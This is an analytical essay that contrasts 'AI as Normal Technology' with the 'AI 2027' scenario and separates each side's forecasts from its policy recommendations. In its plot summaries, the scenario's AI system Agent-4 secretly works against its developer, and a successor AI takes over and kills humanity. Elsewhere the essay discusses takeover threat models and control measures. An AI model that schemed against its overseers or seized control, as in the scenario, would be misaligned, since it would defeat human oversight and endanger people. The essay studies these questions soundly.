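# Forecasts and recommendations in the dispute between AI as Normal Technology and AI takeover scenarios

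## The two texts and the difference between predicting and recommending

In April 2025 two groups of writers published long accounts of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. One group expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people in charge of it throughout. The other thinks it plausible that within a few years AI will far exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, a level usually called *superintelligence*. In this group's view, AI systems may then gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will, which is known as an *AI takeover*. The groups disagree about both what will happen and what governments and companies should do, and these two disagreements are easy to confuse.

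*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Its four parts cover the speed of progress, what a world with advanced AI might look like, risks, and policy. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their goal as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not imply a small effect. They expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades because *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use, requires firms and institutions to reorganise their work, which they do slowly. In the world they describe, AI becomes far more advanced than it was in 2025, people and organisations keep control of it, and a growing share of human work is supervising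 it. They regard superintelligence, as most people conceive of it, as an incoherent idea. They offer all this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

The other text, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that begins in mid-2025 and proceeds mostly month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. His coauthors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, who was a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. By the autumn of 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, outperforms human researchers and is secretly working against the company. After a memo about this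 leaks, the government steps in, and a joint committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in 2030 a successor system kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain backtracks and builds systems whose reasoning its researchers can read. Humans stay in control, but a committee of at most twenty executives and officials holds most of the power.

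### Five terms

A *forecast*, or prediction, is a claim about what will happen, and events can show it to be right or wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast when they write that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at predicting elections. A forecast differs from a description, which is a claim about how things are now that anyone can check today.

A *conditional forecast* is a claim about what will happen if a stated condition holds, so it can be tested only if the condition is met. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by contributors to both texts published in Asterisk later in 2025, makes one. It says that if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and cheaper, then "things would not be normal at all". The two sides disagree about whether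 that condition will be met. Alexander's summary of the AI 2027 story, in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), is also conditional. If the AI is misaligned, so that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, it could move against humans as early as 2030. If the developers succeed in aligning it, power ends up by default with a few dozen technology magnates and government officials.

A *recommendation*, or prescription, is a claim about what people or governments should do. An example is "Governments should require AI developers to disclose their safety measures," which is close to a recommendation in the joint statement. Events can't directly refute a recommendation, but they can show that the reasons people gave for it were wrong.

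A *scenario*, such as *AI 2027*, is a detailed story of one possible future. Adding detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If it contains ten independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. So someone who writes a scenario can believe in its general shape while expecting to be wrong about much of it, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say this about theirs. They centred the story on 2027 because they thought that was the single most likely year. Their medians were later, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI moves faster than in about four out of five of the futures they had in mind.

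The word "scenario" can also refer to a forecast, a warning or a plan. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". A reader who skipped both introductions could easily take the two texts for the same kind of document. *AI 2040* also includes a conditional forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

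A *bridge premise* is an additional claim that someone needs to get from a forecast to a recommendation. It can be about values, a policy's drawbacks or what the policy would achieve. For example, anyone who wants a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development needs the premise that it would slow both countries' projects, not just those of the more honest country.

### Why a forecast alone recommends nothing

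Suppose a forecaster predicts rain this afternoon. The forecast is a reason to carry an umbrella only for someone who minds getting wet. A swimmer walking to an outdoor pool can fully accept the forecast and still leave the umbrella at home. So can someone who hates getting wet but knows the wind will turn the umbrella inside out.

The dependence is easy to write down. Let p be the probability of rain, h how much a person minds being soaked, r the share of the soaking that an umbrella prevents, and c the nuisance of carrying it. The umbrella is worth taking when

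p × r × h > c.

The weather forecast supplies only p. If h is 10, r is 0.8 and c is 2 for a walker, a 90% chance of rain makes the left side 7.2, so the walker should take the umbrella. For the swimmer h is perhaps 1, which lowers the left side to 0.72, and the same forecast supports the opposite advice. If the chance of rain falls to 30%, the walker's figure drops to 2.4, which is still more than 2, so the advice stays the same despite the very different forecast. People can therefore reasonably act alike or differently whether or not they agree about the weather.

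David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from premises that only concern what is. The forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 unless governments intervene therefore doesn't establish that governments should slow it down. To conclude that, a person also has to believe that an early arrival would be very bad, that a slowdown would make the bad outcome less likely instead of handing the lead to a less careful developer, and that the slowdown is worth what people would forgo in the meantime, such as new medicines. An executive who thinks a slowdown would only hand the lead to a less careful developer could accept the forecast and conclude that the right response is to go faster.

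Kokotajlo and colleagues included this argument in their story. In October 2027, the worried researchers want to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, which is a dispute about facts. But they also point out that the Chinese competitor is two months behind and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. Nobody on the committee disputes the two-month gap, but the members disagree about how to respond to it.

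The normal technology view, which holds that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology and that societies should govern it as one, also needs bridge premises. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Their view depends heavily on this claim, because slow diffusion alone would show only that such interventions are less urgent, not that they do harm. The claim is partly a forecast of what the interventions would do, so evidence from earlier technologies can bear on it. Many bridge premises are partly forecasts in this way. Evidence can settle whether a measure works, even though it cannot settle how much people should mind the outcome it is meant to prevent.

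People with very different forecasts can also make the same recommendations. In the statement that Asterisk published, contributors to both texts call for independent audits of advanced AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise inside government. They can support these measures without agreeing about 2035, provided they agree that the measures would help in either future and have few drawbacks if one forecast proves wrong.

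The outcome someone expects can also differ from the one they endorse. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the race ending was the more plausible of their two, but they plainly do not want it. *AI 2040* recommends a plan, but Rodriguez and Cox report in a write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum that its authors give that plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended recommending it anyway, on the ground that it is still good "to recommend what would actually be good" when the audience will probably not listen. This position is coherent, just as a doctor may tell a patient to stop smoking while privately putting the odds of success no higher than that.

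Narayanan and Kapoor might object to separating predictions from recommendations. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another. They warn that if a single statement is taken out and interpreted from within a rival worldview, its author will look clueless. They also say that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, and that the particular impacts they predict matter less. They have a point about how people misread each other, but the parts of a worldview can still be tested. In the original essay they say they tried to make predictions that can reveal whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and readers can only use the predictions this way if they can tell them from the advice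 printed next to them.

### How the two kinds of claim get mixed

Predictions and recommendations can be hard to tell apart because a single sentence can make both. Narayanan and Kapoor openly present the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They also view AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations. In the later guide, they write that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". Each of these statements combines a claim that evidence can test with a claim about what would be right.

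Suppose that in 2035 a power company has handed its grid to an AI system that its engineers can no longer overrule. Either the prediction that people would keep control was wrong, or the company ignored good advice. A reader can't tell which from a sentence saying that people "can and should" keep control. For both texts, we therefore need to ask which claims events could refute, and whether the recommendations would still stand if they did.

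A writer can also publish a forecast to change what people do. *AI 2027* says in its introduction that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the goal is predictive accuracy. A few lines later, it hopes to start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". Kokotajlo's launch note, reposted by a forum member named Manuel, expresses the hope that the story will help people prepare. These aims are compatible. A coastguard issues a storm warning to get boats into harbour, and the warning can still be judged on its accuracy. *AI 2027* does give one piece of advice, in a box whose title says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. It rejects many of the choices its characters make in both endings, but considers slowing down better than racing.

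They also anticipated the suspicion. In a footnote, which a commenter quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *se gyges response to ai 2027*, they deny mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. They add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The more readers they persuade to act on that hope, the less accurate their forecast may turn out to be. But the forecast may not have the effect they hope for. A frightening story about a race could lead governments to stop racing, or it could convince them that a race is on and that they need to win it. The questions, then, are whether publishing a forecast makes the predicted outcome more or less likely, and whether any forecast about AI has demonstrably affected events at all.

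Finally, whether a forecast comes true can depend on what people decide after reading it, whatever the writer's motives. An astronomer may publish the date of an eclipse so that people will buy protective glasses, but their decisions don't affect the eclipse. Executives, officials and voters, however, decide how fast AI development goes, and some of them read forecasts about it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues make the ending depend on a committee vote of 6 to 4, so two changed votes would have led toward the other ending. Narayanan and Kapoor give human choice an even larger role. They write that human, institutional and political agency could bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, and conclude that their thesis is "as much a prescription as a prediction".

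Taken literally, this makes the accuracy of their forecast depend partly on whether people follow their advice, which makes the forecast hard to score. If governments prevent a takeover by acting on *AI 2027*, it is unclear whether its forecast was wrong. It is also unclear how to score Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast if institutions neglect the work they prescribe and AI then stops behaving like a normal technology.

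## What AI as Normal Technology predicts and what it recommends

All four parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mix description, prediction and advice, so anyone scoring their forecast first has to decide which sentences belong to it.

### The argument in its authors' terms

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its social effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people and firms decide whether to use them, and use spreads as organisations, habits and laws adjust. An AI laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until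 they redesigned the whole layout of their buildings around production lines.

Progress is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

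Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. People who fear a takeover expect growing capability to give AI systems power, so they work on aligning the systems with human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from acquiring that much power. They borrow methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, and the rule of "least privilege", which gives each program access only to what it needs. They also want the main defences against misuse to be outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but a spam filter can catch the fraud when the email arrives.

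Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show whether the risk is really above zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, where further observation is unlikely to resolve much of the uncertainty.

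### Sorting the claims

The essay's main claims fall out roughly as follows. For the prescriptions, the last column gives evidence against the reasons behind them.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI took up only 0.5–3.5% of US work hours in August 2024 | Description | Better data on the same period |
| Most tools that predict people's behaviour for high-stakes decisions use decades-old statistics | Description | An inventory showing otherwise |
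| Transformative economic effects will take decades | Prediction | A sudden jump in automation across many sectors |
| People and organisations will keep control of AI | Prediction | Important systems that their operators can't overrule |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events | Prediction | A long series of matched forecasts that AI clearly wins |
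| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest | Prediction | Experiments in which people give up something that matters to them |
| Governments should make reducing uncertainty a leading goal | Prescription | Signs that better evidence changes no decisions |
| Governments should build resilience | Prescription | Signs that the defences fail, or cost more than the harm |
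| Governments should reject nonproliferation | Prescription | Signs that limits on access work and cost little |

The two sides disagree even about how to describe current AI use. The survey behind the work-hours figure also found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which made headlines. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the work-hours figure because most of those adults used it rarely. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander answers for the *AI 2027* team that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Neither side disputes the survey, but their choice of measure will affect how they read later ones.

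Narayanan and Kapoor base their predictions about forecasting and persuasion on an argument about how far AI could reduce human error. Speed lets a computer far outplay any person at chess, but elections involve so much chance that, they argue, trained people already forecast them nearly as well as anyone could. On persuasion, they stress what people stand to lose by being persuaded. They criticise tests in which participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, or had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. The predictions don't define "meaningfully" numerically, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for familiar human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience. Anyone scoring the predictions would have to settle this in advance.

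To reduce uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments fund research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, since little is known about this. They also want governments to support joint studies by researchers who disagree, and to judge any AI policy partly by how much evidence it will produce. They sort their proposals for resilience into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever AI turns out to be. These three include protecting the free press, defending researchers from legal threats and setting up early warning systems. The fourth group, which includes open model releases and competition among developers, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

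### Sentences that do two jobs

In the phrase "can and should remain in control of," "can" means that control is feasible, for which the engineering methods are the evidence, and "should" expresses a value. Neither is a prediction that people *will* keep control. To predict that, we also need to know what will motivate them. A firm may be able to control its AI system, agree that it should, and still hand over too much control because a competitor did.

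Elsewhere in the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor do give a motive for keeping AI under control. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using, so the market provides most of the incentive and regulation adds to it. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had the strongest safety record, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies neglected safety, the market didn't correct them, and regulators were slow. They think the two cases differ partly because anyone can trace a crash to the car, whereas researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to society. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media, so their prediction of continued control is much better supported for the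 first kind of use.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the limits on what AI systems can do "are (and should be) external". Some of these limits exist regardless of what anyone wants. For example, a drug trial takes years partly because the disease takes years to run its course. Other limits are imposed by people, such as the evidence a regulator requires before approving the drug, and a government could drop those next year. For limits that people impose, the recommendation ("should be") helps keep the description ("are") true, because these limits stay external only as long as people continue to think they should.

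Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, want to remove some of the limits on how fast AI spreads. They complain of excessive procedure in government and point out that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. They would like governments to speed up the use of AI through worker training, open data and clearer liability rules. These measures would make AI spread faster, perhaps faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Following their advice about control, by contrast, would make their prediction that people will keep control of AI more likely to come true. If AI spreads quickly in the 2030s, that could mean they overestimated the obstacles, or that governments took their advice and removed some. Telling which would require a record of which obstacles disappeared and why.

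### "As much a prescription as a prediction"

Before the guide came out in September 2025, the *AI 2027* team had been asking Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027. They replied that it would look pretty much like 2025. The team then pressed them about 2035 and 2045, and regarded the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that writing such scenarios only makes sense within the rival worldview. They think the outcome depends on human choices, which could lead even to the future in *AI 2027*, so they call the thesis partly a prescription.

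It is surprising that writers who regard superintelligence as incoherent concede that human choices could bring it about. The two positions are compatible if the danger comes from AI systems' power rather than their intelligence, because people could give the systems too much autonomy and access however we describe their minds. In the original essay, they worry about "superintelligence in the sense of power" and argue that safety measures which centralise control could help to create it. On this reading, their forecast that AI will stay normal depends partly on institutions doing their job. Since normal AI is their median outcome, they presumably expect institutions to do that job reasonably well.

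According to the guide, the core causal claim of the thesis is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many opportunities to intervene along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a very weak claim" and admit that many readers will find it almost tautological. They state it because the superintelligence view contradicts it, and that view seems just as self-evident to the people who hold it.

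The same account explains why Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers to ignore news about capabilities. Interest in their essay rose after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, disappointed many users. They thought this was strange, because they had never predicted that progress would stall. They had predicted slow effects even if progress continued, much as factories in 1890 would still have needed redesigning if generators had improved. For the same reason, they wrote, a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

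### What could prove the forecast wrong

If risks arise only on deployment, no catastrophe should start with a system that its developer is still using only in-house. This prediction could prove false, so the thesis is not a tautology. The AI Futures Project expects the danger to begin with such an in-house system. In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI laboratories, followed by governments and the military. Laboratories are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence of how quickly laboratories will adopt it. A takeover could therefore happen even if AI spreads slowly through almost every sector, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

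Their advice about breakthroughs is also too strong. The predictions about forecasting and persuasion are about capabilities. If an AI system clearly beat teams of trained forecasters, it would refute one of them that day, even if no firm ever bought the system. And in a footnote to the guide they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. That has a consequence for ordinary breakthroughs, because

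P(wrong) = P(RSI) × P(wrong | RSI) + P(no RSI) × P(wrong | no RSI).

Suppose the thesis has a 40% chance of being wrong with RSI and a 10% chance without it. (Narayanan and Kapoor give no such figures.) If a breakthrough raises the chance of RSI from 20% to 30% and changes nothing else, the chance that the thesis is wrong rises from 16% to 19%. This increase is small, so they are right that one product launch shouldn't change anyone's mind, but the increases from a series of breakthroughs would add up.

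Elsewhere in the guide they take a more moderate position. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform a field. They think the arrival of such capabilities wouldn't guarantee a large effect, but would put much more strain on their claims about non-technical barriers. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The date and the product make this test easier to score than most of what is in the essay.

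Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, calls this claim "approximately true by construction". The criticism is fair. The claim can't fail, because a person with an AI system can always copy the system's answer, so the pair need never do worse than the system alone, however good it becomes. A better measure is how much the person adds. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a human teammate can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If that became true of medicine and law, their claim about intelligence would still hold, but their expectation that people will spend their working days supervising AI would look doubtful. Their prediction about forecasting mostly avoids the problem, because it limits the human teams to "simple automated tools".

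The forecast can be proved wrong, though some parts could be proved wrong sooner than others. A sudden economic transformation in the next few years would refute the claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy, but confirming that claim will take decades.

### The "missing quadrant"

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a new nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and restated the view in four theses, none of which contains the word "normal". The theses are that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology; that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will; that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform; and that a broad range of defences is needed, with resilience at the centre. Descriptions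 and recommendations are easier to separate in this version than in the 2025 one, because only the thesis about institutions combines the two.

Kapoor and colleagues also chart views of AI by how seriously people take its transformative potential (the vertical axis) and the bottlenecks (the horizontal axis). Technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, are at the top left. People who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and want the technology to fit around them are at the bottom right. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves at the top right, taking both seriously, and think too little work does the same.

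These axes are ambiguous, because "taking something seriously" can mean believing that it is likely or giving it weight in deciding what to do. The top left corner groups people by what they believe. It includes AI executives who look forward to rapid transformation and some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow the development of capabilities. They share only a forecast and recommend opposite things. The bottom right corner groups people more by what they want. A union leader, for example, might expect AI to eliminate most translation jobs and fight it for that reason. She would be taking its potential seriously, but her policies would put her at the bottom of the chart.

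Kapoor and colleagues' example from medicine supports the same point. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone in the opposite corner, at the bottom right, replies that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply is correct, but they complain that the conversation usually stops there instead of moving on to whether drug testing could be made faster, for example with computer simulations. They agree with people in the bottom-right corner about the facts but not about what to do next. The horizontal axis can be read as a scale of belief, but the vertical one seems to measure both belief in AI's potential and a wish to see it realised.

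The research plans in the same essay are more useful for forecasting. The first item is now recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed in 2025. They argue that forecasters rely too heavily on tasks where success is easy to check, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they first tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They will repeat the tests with newer models, so they are now looking for the kind of capability news that they told readers in 2025 not to worry about.

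### One word for three claims

Several critics object to the word "normal". Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that the word bridges fact and value, "whispering in your ear that what is normal is also all right". In medicine it can mean either average or healthy, and the average heart in a population isn't always healthy. When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, a reader may likewise take them to mean that AI spreads as earlier technologies did, that it will continue to do so, or that we should treat it as we treat them. A survey of office workers is good evidence for the first claim and weaker evidence for the second, but it can't support the third without a further premise connecting how AI spreads to how we should treat it.

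*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection. It distinguishes the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually from the claims that they are continuous with the past and that AI is normal, since a slow transformation could still be unlike any earlier one. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in 2025, was "deeply sympathetic" to the argument but worried about the word "normal". Lee Vinsel argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", a description that someone could accept while still fearing a takeover.

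Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but say it wouldn't have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception. They add that they aren't dividing technologies into normal and abnormal ones. In a May 2026 essay for their newsletter, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs but not their argument about misuse. They explain that the jobs argument depends on slow diffusion, whereas the misuse argument depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adapt.

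This reply answers the charge of confusion by conceding that the claims need different evidence. It also fits poorly with other parts of the guide, where the authors warn that people who mix the two worldviews may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and predict that if they themselves are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". They also say there that the arguments about jobs and about safety barely overlap. If so, one could easily fail while the other holds. It seems better to accept that the arguments are separate and score each one on its own.

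### Whether "normal" means inevitable

Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, makes a different objection in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She argues that calling AI normal places it in a story of progress, in which science and technology move inevitably in one direction. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in post-war America and concluded that engineers served the interests of owners and government agencies rather than being neutral agents of progress. Watters says people keep hearing that they must surrender to AI, whether it brings doom or abundance, and she insists that they have a choice. She acknowledges that her reading of the 2025 essay may be ungenerous.

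"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, and does not use "normal" to mean mundane. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject *technological determinism*, the idea that a technology's own logic decides its effects on society. In a 2025 interview with Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said that "we have the agency to shape it as normal technology", and that people and institutions should govern how AI spreads. He and Kapoor also consider power, and the risks they take most seriously include inequality, mass surveillance and worse working conditions, all of which they trace to people using AI for their own ends.

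But Watters asks whether people may refuse AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss how they should adopt it. They end the guide by agreeing with AI's boosters that it "is not going away" and won't become a niche that most people can ignore. That is a forecast, and rejecting determinism doesn't support it. One of their own examples suggests that refusal is possible. In discussing arms races, they mention that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries, which people generally think severely held it back. If a backlash can do that to a normal technology, then calling AI normal doesn't make its spread inevitable, and a school that wants to do without it needn't first show that AI is abnormal.

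## What AI 2027 predicts and what its authors recommend

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo and colleagues deny mixing prediction with advice. "We emphatically are not doing this," they write in footnote 4 of *AI 2027*, where they answer the charge that they want a self-fulfilling prophecy by saying they hope the story never comes true.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is useful to someone who wants the predicted event, such as a bank manager who announces that the bank is sound so that customers leave their money in it. A sceptical reader of *AI 2027* is more likely to suspect that the authors fear the outcome they describe and published a frightening account of it to make governments slow AI down. Anyone doing that would also hope the forecast fails, so the footnote doesn't rule this out. Neither does the authors' stated wish to start a conversation about steering toward good futures. To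 test the suspicion, we have to look at how they wrote the story, what it contains and what readers have done with it.

### How the authors wrote the two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and did it again. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that each step was their best guess at the most likely continuation. They also drew on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. They reached the race ending, and they say in *AI 2027* that they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

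The AI 2027 team wrote the slowdown ending after the race ending, and by a different method. They wanted "a more hopeful way things could end", starting from roughly the same premises, so they chose the kind of outcome first and then looked for a believable route to it, which took several versions. The race ending is a forecast, while the slowdown ending shows one way that things might go well, so the team's claim to be aiming at accuracy applies to it only loosely.

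Even the race ending is probably too smooth. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, discusses the problem in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written in a personal capacity. The researcher compares the step-by-step method to planning a building project. Choosing the most plausible next step each time leaves out wars, scandals and surprise laws, because each is unlikely on its own. But some such surprise will probably happen, and surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. The researcher therefore expected the story to look too fast in hindsight.

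The same piece is harsher about the slowdown ending, which its author thinks contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He finds only the race ending realistic. He accepts that Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't mean the slowdown ending to be realistic, and he likes exercises in hope, but he thinks writers should label them clearly.

Some of the authors' later estimates support part of this objection. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out their recommendation, compares several policies. Under one of them, Plan C, the leading American company gives up some of its lead to work on safety, and readers are referred to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of that story. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, that the authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote both scenarios,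 gives Plan C a 40% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. By his estimate, a world that followed Plan C would more likely than not end in the disaster that the slowdown ending avoids. But a 40% chance is too high for success to count as a miracle, so he and the MIRI researcher still seem to disagree about how hard it is to align AI.

### Whether they wrote it to bring about a slowdown

Several of the authors cared about AI policy before they started work on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and Larsen had founded an advocacy organisation. Alexander says in *Introducing AI 2027* that he helped with both the writing and the publicity. They clearly wanted a large audience, and they had reason to welcome the conclusion frightened readers would draw.

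On the other hand, they planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which suggests they didn't only want readers to accept their own. Kokotajlo also had a motive unrelated to slowing AI. His 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", held up well but was unfinished, and he has described *AI 2027* as partly a way of keeping his promise to finish it.

That history also helps explain the title. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, has complained that putting a year in a title gains attention now but loses credibility later. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. When the team voted on a name, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions with the others had persuaded him that the title should be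 short and include the year. He now thinks only his third choice would have been better than the final title. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of human-level AI was 2028 when the team finished the story, and his coauthors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. The title therefore gives a casual reader an earlier date than any of their medians. This is evidence that they wanted people to notice the story, but a company looking for investors would have had just as much reason to choose the title.

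AI 2027 makes some odd plot choices for a story meant to promote a slowdown. It puts the Chinese competitor only two months behind OpenBrain, which gives its characters their best argument for going faster. In the slowdown ending, the president uses emergency powers to shut down OpenBrain's main American rivals and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, and a small committee ends up in charge of the world.

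Both endings of AI 2027 follow from a single committee vote, though, so the story suggests that the decision to slow down settles whether humanity survives. Lifland's later estimates imply a much smaller effect, with a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover in a race and 40% under Plan C. These estimates are for policies that begin in 2029, so they match the story only roughly. A story with one ending for each choice can't show a difference in odds, which matters if readers treat it as a forecast.

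### Whether the models lend the story too much authority

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a "scary and vivid manifesto" and remarked on its thriller-like flourishes and fancy graphs. A computational physicist who went through the team's code thought that the story spread so widely because it came with research that looked rigorous, and that the research didn't deserve the trust people put in it.

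His main example was a curve for the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. The team gave a good part of the probability to a version in which the length keeps doubling and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for all the doublings that will ever happen is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

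The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever length it started from. When one reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still put the most likely arrival of superhuman programming in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The forecast therefore depends little on how long today's AI can work. The team also chose the 10% figure without much justification.

Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and revised the model. The team may still have been right to expect faster-than-exponential growth. Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, that such growth seemed to be happening, although the best models had become too good for the test that measures it. Such growth would count in favour of the team's judgement, but it wouldn't make the original curve any better supported.

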